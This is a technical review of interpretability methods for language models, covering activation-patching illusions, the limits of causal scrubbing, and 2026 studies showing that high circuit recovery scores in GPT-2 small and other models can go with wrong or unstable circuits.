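A patch can also succeed by making the network do something it doesn't normally do. Makelov and colleagues found this with patches to a single direction in a component's activations. Researchers patch directions because a feature, such as which of two names came first, often seems to correspond to a direction and not to a whole head or MLP. If $h$ is the activation in the run being patched, $h'$ the activation in the other run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

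$$h_\text{patched} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

This replaces the activation's coordinate along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for one order of the names and −1 for the other, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0, although changing it would affect later components. Patching the first coordinate has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But patching from $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$ along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0, -1)$. The difference between the runs in the first coordinate has changed the second, which later components read.

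Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. For an input $x$, the hidden activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Patched direction | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
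| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal scores as well as $h_3$, the unit that carries the number when nobody intervenes.

A real example involves an MLP in GPT-2 small that lies between the heads in the IOI circuit that steer attention away from the repeated name and the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so its activations can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the rest of the model.

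They used gradient descent to find a direction whose patching makes the model behave as if the two names had traded places. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream just after that layer. They then split each direction into a part that later components can read and a part they can't. For the residual stream, they counted as readable only what the name movers use to compute their attention. The table gives the fractional logit difference decrease, where a high value means a successful patch.

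| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| only the unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, removing the unreadable part eliminates most of the patch's effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, removing it makes little difference. The patch also makes the MLP's output depend strongly on the order of the names, when it normally depends on that order only weakly. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer.

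The best evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues scaled the weights so that the outputs were the usual size, trained a new direction in its activations, and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the patch's success must depend on the layer's position rather than on what the layer learned.

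They found the same pattern when they patched facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method for editing facts by changing a model's weights. This would explain why the method can work at layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method that found the directions, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, and that a direction's partial reliance on such variation is simply a fact about the network.

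Their main objection is that the splitting test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, $h_3$ splits into a readable part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ and an unreadable part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. They calculate that patching 5 into 1 with the readable part alone changes the output to 1.8, only 20% of the change that $h_3$ produces.

That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. The original paper's test patches the whole direction in which the part points, so the part must be rescaled to length 1, which makes the output 5. Wu, Geiger and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. Their doubt about the test is still justified in this network, because the output depends on only one direction. The readable parts of $h_3$ and the diagonal are therefore the same after rescaling, and both pass. The test is less trivial in GPT-2,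 where the MLP has 768 outputs, and the MLP direction failed it there.

Makelov and colleagues show that the copying network's hidden layer can also be described in rotated coordinates, one of which is the diagonal. In that description, the network copies the input to the diagonal and reads the output from it, while one of the other two coordinates is unread and the other is inactive. Nothing in the network makes either description more correct. The argument about GPT-2 therefore depends on the assumption that heads and MLPs are meaningful units, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge.

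They also can't rule out that the MLP contains two representations of the name order whose effects normally cancel, so patching only one has an effect. They think this is unlikely because it would probably mean that every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair. The experiment with random weights supports their view, since it would be odd to say that an untrained MLP has two representations of name order.

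Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object to the output measure, because the logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right answer goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. They regard a patch that changes only 4.2% of the model's answers as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, patching the MLP changed about 4% of answers, and patching the residual stream changed about 70%.

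That example starts from a logit difference of almost zero. On IOI, a 46.7% drop lowers the odds for the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Still, a researcher who required the model's answers to change would have dismissed this direction. Both groups also agree that the MLP matters little for the task.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so its success shows only that some direction can force a particular answer.

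Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to control the model's output can ignore whether the path existed before the patch, but that is the main question for someone who wants to know how the unpatched model chooses between Mary and John.

### Hypotheses that causal scrubbing can't separate

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what components compute by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the claims are true. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small programs whose workings they knew.

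One program adds four digits from left to right. Causal scrubbing was used to test 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the program might add them. Every order gives the same total, but only the true order and the one that exchanges the first two digits had a loss of zero. The others assign wrong partial sums to the intermediate steps, so the swaps made during scrubbing change the total. Causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish algorithms that produce the same output if the hypotheses differ about the intermediate results.

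The score can't detect an error inside a single step. Another program takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis was that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The loss was zero, so the hypothesis recovered 100%, even though the program compares the digits' reciprocals and not the digits.

Causal scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. For positive numbers, the two conditions are always true or false together, so they allow the same swaps and get the same score. Describing the program in more detail wouldn't help here. An activation that holds $1/x_0$ allows the same swaps as one that holds $x_0$, because each value of one corresponds to a single value of the other.

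Inputs with mixed signs would expose the error. If $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -2$, then $x_0 > x_1$ is true but $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ is false. The hypothesis would then allow swaps between inputs with different outputs, and the loss would rise. Inspecting the activations would also reveal the reciprocals.

More detail does help with other hypotheses. If a hypothesis treats sorting a list as one step, the test can't show whether a network uses quicksort or mergesort. But a reader pointed out in the comments that a hypothesis that breaks quicksort into its steps would fail on a network that uses mergesort. Scheurer and colleagues also built cases where a hypothesis whose outputs differed from the program's scored 100% because errors on different inputs cancelled out.

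Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, replied in the comments that the method computes a strong prediction from a hypothesis, namely that all the swaps together should leave the average output unchanged if the hypothesis is true. "False hypotheses can make true predictions", he wrote, which is why some of them pass. He regretted that he and his colleagues had presented the method as a test of hypotheses instead of a way to derive a checkable prediction.

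He also suggested searching for the most damaging allowed swaps instead of choosing swaps at random. One of the post's authors agreed that this would probably catch their examples of cancellation, but expected it to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. The search wouldn't catch the reciprocals example, because no allowed swap changes the answer on positive numbers.

### Does broad testing rule out wrong accounts?

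One can defend recovery scores by noting that careful researchers don't rely on a single test. A circuit that scores well on thousands of varied prompts, under several interventions, has passed many tests it could have failed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a precise version of this argument. If at least one candidate explanation predicts every result exactly, adding a test can rule out candidates that fit but can never add new ones. In the two-path network, a second intervention is enough to distinguish the circuit with $A$ alone from the circuit with both components. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally common, and an ablated component is replaced with its value on a random input instead of zero. With $A$ alone in the circuit, the output is still always 1 when $X$ is 1, but it is also 1 half the time when $X$ is 0. The score drops from 100% to 50%, while the circuit with both components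 still scores 100%.

Adding prompts and adding interventions reveal different errors. Under zero ablation, no number of extra prompts would show that the circuit with $A$ alone is wrong, since $A$ and $B$ agree on every input. In the reciprocal example, new inputs would reveal the error, but more swaps among positive numbers would not. The MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on names, objects, places and a sentence template that weren't in its training data, and it failed only when Makelov and colleagues changed the intervention.

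Even after interventions on individual steps, several accounts of the mechanism may still fit the results, as the 159 assignments in the XOR network show. With real circuits, no candidate fits exactly, so researchers have to decide how much error to tolerate. The more error they tolerate, the more candidates qualify.

A model can also use different mechanisms for different prompts in a broad set. In GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each of many subject-verb agreement prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. A circuit that scores well on all the templates together may therefore be a union of mechanisms, with each prompt using only some of it. Low overlap doesn't prove this, since a model can have several sufficient circuits for the same prompt. But the division by template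 is hard to explain as chance, and a circuit found on one sentence structure can favour the wrong verbs on another.

Comparing more of the output also makes a test harder. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one reader asked why the method compares average losses instead of the two models' outputs on each input. A defender of the average replied that an explanation of why a model does well needn't reproduce random interference that makes no difference overall. The reader objected that a heuristic with no net effect on the test data might determine how the model performs on other data. The average is enough to explain performance on the test prompts, but the reader is right that it's a poor basis for predicting behaviour on other data.

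Using multiple tests therefore guards against a wrong account only if at least one of them can distinguish it from the right one. A circuit that keeps its score under a second intervention chosen to expose a backup path has passed a serious test for backups, whereas testing it on ten thousand more prompts from the same templates adds much less evidence.

### What a low score refutes

Shlegeris doesn't see how a hypothesis can be true if it fails causal scrubbing, although he is unsure how bad a middling score is. He is right about the hypothesis as a whole, because if it implies that certain swaps are harmless and they aren't, something in it is false. But a hypothesis about a circuit usually combines many claims, and you can't tell from the score which one is false.

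Suppose a network computes the logical function $A \text{ and } B$. A circuit with $A$ alone scores 0% under zero ablation, although $A$ is half of the mechanism. A chain of ten heads with one missing can also score close to zero, even if the researchers have described the other nine correctly. Adding a hundred idle heads to the complete chain leaves its score at 100%. Because the score drops sharply when components are missing but doesn't drop when idle ones are added, a low-scoring circuit can be closer to the true mechanism than a high-scoring one.

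A weak effect for a single component is also poor evidence that the component isn't involved, since a redundant path can hide its contribution. The −8% for the whole MLP in GPT-2 could also come from two representations inside it that cancel out, so Makelov and colleagues needed further arguments against that possibility.

A low score sometimes comes from a problem with the measurement. The replacement values may disrupt components that would otherwise work, or the gap may be close to zero, which is how Wu, Tonin and Cevher explain the most extreme scores on single prompts. If the circuit's raw output is far from the full model's under several ablations, these explanations no longer apply, and the circuit is almost certainly not sufficient for the behaviour.

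## How often high scores go with wrong circuits in language models

Nobody can directly count how many high-scoring circuits in language models have the wrong mechanism, because that would require knowing the right one. Three studies from August to October 2026 tested properties that are easier to check. The first tested whether circuits repeat the model's mistakes, the second whether the circuit with the higher score also reproduces the model's answers better, and the third whether researchers who make different reasonable choices end up with similar circuits. The first two studies come from largely the same team, and all three rely heavily on GPT-2 small.

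### Do circuits repeat the model's mistakes?

If a circuit explains how a model chooses between two names, it should choose the wrong name when the model does. An average score hardly tests this when mistakes are rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI test prompts. A program that always gave the right name would match the model on 99.1% of the prompts but reproduce none of its mistakes.

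The study therefore measures agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit has a recovery score of 0.956. It gives the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two names at random. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gives the right name.

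Three automatic searches minimized the KL divergence from the model's output, an objective that rewards reproducing the model's errors. Only EAP-IG reproduced more of these errors than the hand-found circuit under every ablation, and it still missed about half or more of them. The table gives each circuit's recovery score, followed by the share of the model's errors it reproduces.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Learned constants |
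|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956; 15.2% | 0.644; 40.6% | 0.906; 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167; 11.8% | 0.887; 24.8% | 0.869; 8.1% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987; 41.7% | 0.905; 51.4% | 0.985; 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | 1.486; 11.4% | 1.002; 17.6% | 0.971; 15.2% |

With mean ablation, all four circuits match between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's correct answers. The two that score above 1 reproduce the fewest of its errors, as expected of circuits that overshoot. A score close to 1 doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the errors either. Under resampling, Edge Pruning's circuit scores 1.002 but reproduces only 17.6% of them.

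With resampling, the hand-found circuit reproduces more of the model's errors, mostly because it makes more mistakes overall. It gives the wrong name on 8.8% of the prompts that the model gets right. Because the model gets far more prompts right than wrong, only about 4% of the circuit's mistakes are ones the model also makes.

The pattern is less uniform on other tasks. A four-layer model that completes Python documentation chooses among 14 possible answers and gets 35% of its prompts wrong. The hand-found circuit for this task scores 1.017 with mean ablation and reproduces 35.8% of the errors. An EAP-IG circuit has the lowest score in the documentation tests, 0.651, but reproduces the largest share of the errors, 69.4%. It matches a slightly smaller share of the correct answers, 65.6%.

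The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits match a model's errors less often than its correct answers. Gemma-2 2B wrongly answered 38% of the difficult school science questions used to search for circuits. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

Giving the model's errors more weight during the search helps the circuit reproduce them, but it also makes the circuit match fewer of the model's correct answers. When errors made up half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because the model gets nearly all prompts right, that drop affects many more prompts than the gain does.

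### Mistakes are often close calls

A model's mistakes may be hard to reproduce only because they are close calls, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse. To check this, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* paired 805 of the 884 IOI errors with a prompt the model answered correctly and on which the gap between its top two answers was the same to within 0.1 logits.

| Circuit and ablation | Agreement on all correct prompts | Agreement on paired correct prompts | Agreement on paired errors |
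|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, mean | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Found by hand, resampling | 91.2% | 71.3% | 40.0% |
| EAP-IG, mean | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| EAP-IG, resampling | 97.8% | 73.4% | 51.8% |

Close calls explain almost none of the difference for the hand-found circuit with mean ablation. For the EAP-IG circuit, they explain about a third of it with mean ablation and about half with resampling.

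Close answers matter more on the science questions. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections matches 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall but only 46.7% of the close ones. It reproduces 54.9% of the errors, so it does no worse on errors than on close correct answers. On the easier science questions, Gemma-2 2B's circuits with 5% to 20% of the connections still match 15 to 21 percentage points more of the correct answers than of the errors after pairing. The same series of circuits has a CMD of 0.04, which is close to perfect.

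Pairing can't rule out that a circuit is simply biased towards the right answer. Suppose the model's logit difference is 0.5 on one prompt and −0.5 on another, and the circuit adds 1 to both, giving 1.5 and 0.5. The circuit gets both prompts right, so it matches the model on the first but fails to reproduce its error on the second, even though the model's logit differences were equally far from zero. Testing for this bias requires subtracting the shift from the circuit's logit differences and checking whether the model's errors return.

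### Restoring the omitted heads

The study made this comparison while trying to repair the hand-found IOI circuit. The search covered 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each restoring an omitted head at a particular token position. It selected 63 additions to reproduce more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers. The test used 26,000 new prompts, and the model got 225 of them wrong.

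| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Original with its output shifted towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Original with comparable random additions | 17.3% to 41.3%, median 29.3% | not given here |
| Original with the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

Shifting the output towards the wrong name recovers few of the errors missing from the original circuit, so a constant bias towards the right answer doesn't fully explain the circuit's failure. Restoring random heads helps somewhat, but much less than restoring the selected heads, which recovers 137 errors and loses 106 correct answers.

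The repaired circuit still differs considerably from the model. It gives the wrong name on about 276 prompts that the model gets right, while the two share 169 errors. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the search was meant to allow. The additions also make the circuit more than three times as large.

The repair does show where some of the mistakes come from. Given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". The restored heads add information about the object, in this case the bone, and this changes the signal that normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Copying only the changed signal into the original circuit reproduces 120 of the 137 recovered errors. Replacing the object information with that for "snack" corrects 107 of them.

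An earlier paper, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), searched for prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model. The IOI circuit did worst when the object being given was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The circuit was supposed to explain the model's choice between names, but it left out the object's effect on that choice.

Whether this makes the circuit wrong depends on the claim. The circuit is an incomplete account of how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, and it fails on most of the model's mistakes if it is meant to explain the model's choice on each prompt. Reproducing a model's errors also doesn't show that a circuit has the right mechanism. For a Qwen-2.5 0.5B circuit that answers science questions, adding a fixed correction to each answer option's logit raised the share of errors reproduced from 38.5% to 62.8% without changing the circuit.

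### The worse of two circuits can score higher

Researchers often use the score to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested how often this method picks the circuit that is worse at reproducing the model's answers. They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks for which researchers had found circuits by hand: IOI, naming a later year, completing Python documentation and completing acronyms. They also used ten artificial models, each built to contain a known circuit. Within each task, they cut every circuit to the same size so that none could score higher just by being larger.

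The comparison then takes three steps:

1. Score both circuits on 100 prompts by their KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better. Normalizing wouldn't change which one wins, since both have the same task and baseline.
2. On another 100 prompts, measure how often each circuit gives the same answer as the model, with everything outside it resampled from three other prompts in turn. For the year task, count how often the circuit names a later year instead.
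3. Count the pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse in the second step.

The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks with hand-found circuits. Each column heading names the ablation used to compute the score in the first step. The second step always uses resampling.

| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, scored by KL | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
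| EAP-IG, scored by KL | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC, scored by KL | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, scored by KL | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All four methods, scored by KL | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| All four methods, scored by logit difference | 16.4% | 27.0% | 38.2% |
| All four methods, scored by probability difference | 17.6% | 30.4% | 39.9% |

About 15% of the pairs tie in the second step, so a score unrelated to the model's answers would misrank about 42% of all pairs. The KL score is therefore hardly better than chance at choosing between these circuits with zero ablation, and clearly better but still often wrong with resampling.

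The three output measures misrank pairs at similar rates on these tasks, so switching between them wouldn't solve the problem. The rates differ more in the artificial models, where logit difference with resampling misranks 21.7% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL and 7.4% for probability difference. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues count a higher logit difference as better even when it exceeds the full model's.

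### How serious are the misrankings?

Many of these misrankings involve circuits that are nearly equally good. On the four tasks with hand-found circuits, there are 5,316 pairs:

| Ablation used for the score | Misranked pairs | Median difference in agreement | Misranked by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 959 | 0.67 points | 36 (0.7% of all pairs) |
| Mean | 1,467 | 1.00 points | 136 (2.6%) |
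| Zero | 2,192 | 1.67 points | 506 (9.5%) |

On most of these tasks, a circuit gives 300 answers in the second step, one for each combination of 100 prompts and three replacements, so a difference of 0.67 points is two answers. With another 100 prompts, the other circuit could easily score higher, so some of the misrankings probably reflect chance differences between equally good circuits. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they computed the rates.

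The rates also depend on the ablation used in the criterion, which is agreement under resampling. When the score uses zero ablation, some of the disagreement arises because the score and the criterion put different activations around the same circuit. The higher rate for zero ablation doesn't show that it is worse at identifying mechanisms, because a criterion based on zero ablation might have made resampling look unreliable instead. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can also match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

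On the documentation task, even the hand-found circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers, so the better of two circuits is often still a poor explanation.

The true circuits in the artificial models are known, so scores can be checked against them. Geng and colleagues swapped some of the true circuit's connections for others and compared the altered copies with the original. With resampling, the KL score and the agreement criterion ranked the two circuits differently in 2.8% of 1,769 comparisons, and never when agreement differed by 5 points or more. With zero ablation, the rankings differed in 30.5% of comparisons, and in about two thirds of those cases agreement differed by at least 5 points. Resampling thus looks fairly dependable for telling a true circuit from a damaged one, at least by this criterion, though it is less dependable for choosing among circuits found by a search.

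### What replacement activations do to a circuit

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components keep their weights during a test, but many of their inputs change, so they may no longer compute what they do in the intact model.

Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(0,\, s + c - 1)$. The signal $s$ is 1 if the prompt contains a relevant clue and 0 otherwise, while $c$ comes from components outside the circuit and is always 1 in the intact model, so the neuron outputs $s$. If ablation changes $c$ to 0, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the clue. A circuit that includes this neuron can then score lower than one that relies on a less important component whose output doesn't depend on $c$.

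To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs whose agreement differed by at least half a point. They restored some of the intact model's signals in place of the replacement activations, at the same locations for both circuits, and checked whether the circuit with the higher original agreement now scored better. For each pair they tried ten random sets of locations at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. A set counted as a repair only if it reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and the held-out prompts.

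Repairs were found for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, a set of the smallest size was enough, typically restoring 17 connections. The repairs also worked on held-out prompts, so they aren't flukes of particular prompts. Activations from real text can therefore still distort the result when they replace activations from a different prompt.

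But the search made up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing the ranking on both sets of prompts, about 95% of the pairs would have at least one success. The real attempts weren't independent, since later sets often came from within earlier successful ones, but the calculation shows how the search could succeed for 96 out of 100 pairs even if each attempt rarely worked. Restoring most of the signals also brings both circuits close to the full model, where a small change may be enough to reverse their ranking.

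The study reports no control for this, and its appendix states, "we do not run matched random controls". A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that the score had ranked correctly and count how often restoring signals made the ranking wrong. If that also happened in most cases, the experiment would show that rankings are sensitive to the surrounding activations, but not that restoring normal activations tends to correct them. Geng and colleagues also point out that the restored signals may carry information that the circuit can't compute alone.

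Altered activations can also trigger pathways that the model doesn't normally use, as Grant and colleagues had warned. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stay inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so researchers can switch them off to check whether a patch succeeded because of them. Liu and Chen trained patching directions in the altered models on a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the hidden pathways worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches along these directions depended mainly on those pathways.

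In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained direction on subject-verb agreement, but that kind was kept away from the directions the model mainly uses. The test for unusual activity is also unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. These experiments patch one location at a time, whereas a circuit test replaces activations throughout the model, so the 0.8% isn't an estimate for circuits.

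### Different settings, different circuits

The third study, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), tested how much a finding depends on the researcher's choices. It searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small while varying seven things: the search objective, the ablation, the type of corrupted prompt, the output measure, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

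The median pair of circuits shares only 4% of the connections found in either circuit. Mahale also summarised each circuit in a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many connections. Pairs of combinations gave different statements in 73.2% of cases. The most common statement, many connections mainly in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, few connections mainly in late layers, came from 28.5%.

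Much of this variation comes from circuit size. There are 2,492 circuits with 10 connections and 2,067 with 10,000. Even if a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, they share only 0.1% of their combined connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, with those pairs still pointing to different layers. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed more often, in 38.2% of cases, which suggests that the searches do find some real structure.

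Some of the circuits are also poor explanations. The smallest choose the right name only about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. More than half of the accepted circuits came from a single output measure, comprehensiveness, which rejected only 13 of 3,960 combinations. Each of the other three measures rejected at least 63%. The headline figures therefore describe the circuits this procedure accepts, including many that a careful researcher would reject.

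Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one group of words generally worked on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

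Mahale replies that the IOI circuits aren't interchangeable in this way. Two circuits get the same prompts right or wrong only slightly more often than chance would predict from their accuracy (Cohen's kappa is 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This holds even for the most accurate circuits. Two circuits with 95% accuracy would agree on 90.5% of prompts if their mistakes were unrelated, and the observed agreement at the top of the range is 92%. So their mistakes mostly fall on different prompts. This difference in behaviour is real, but it could come either from different mechanisms or from small omissions around a shared one.

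*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, provides a clearer case. On IOI, one search method found a circuit as faithful as those from the standard gradient methods, but it contained none of the heads in the published circuit. Circuits can be stable when only the random seed changes. In the toolkit's tests across 12 combinations of model and task, repeated searches had an average overlap of 80% to 92%. These circuits consist of whole components, which are more likely to overlap than individual connections.

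Mahale is concerned with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. If two competent analysts would file contradictory accounts of the same system, a regulator can't rely on either. Mahale therefore proposes that a provider list the analysis choices that experts could defend, run all the resulting analyses, and file a statement only if a large enough share of them support it. The most common IOI statement, at 41.1%, falls short of the loosest proposed requirement, 80%. Fixing the output measure, the most influential choice, still leaves 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

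Mahale concludes only that the stability of circuits should be measured before anyone files them as evidence, not that they are worthless. The study covers one small model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160M had not been run when it appeared. The proposed rule also depends on who lists the choices. A provider could raise the share by leaving out options that give a different answer, while including circuits that barely beat guessing lowers it. A statement that every analysis supports could still be wrong if they all miss the same part of the mechanism.
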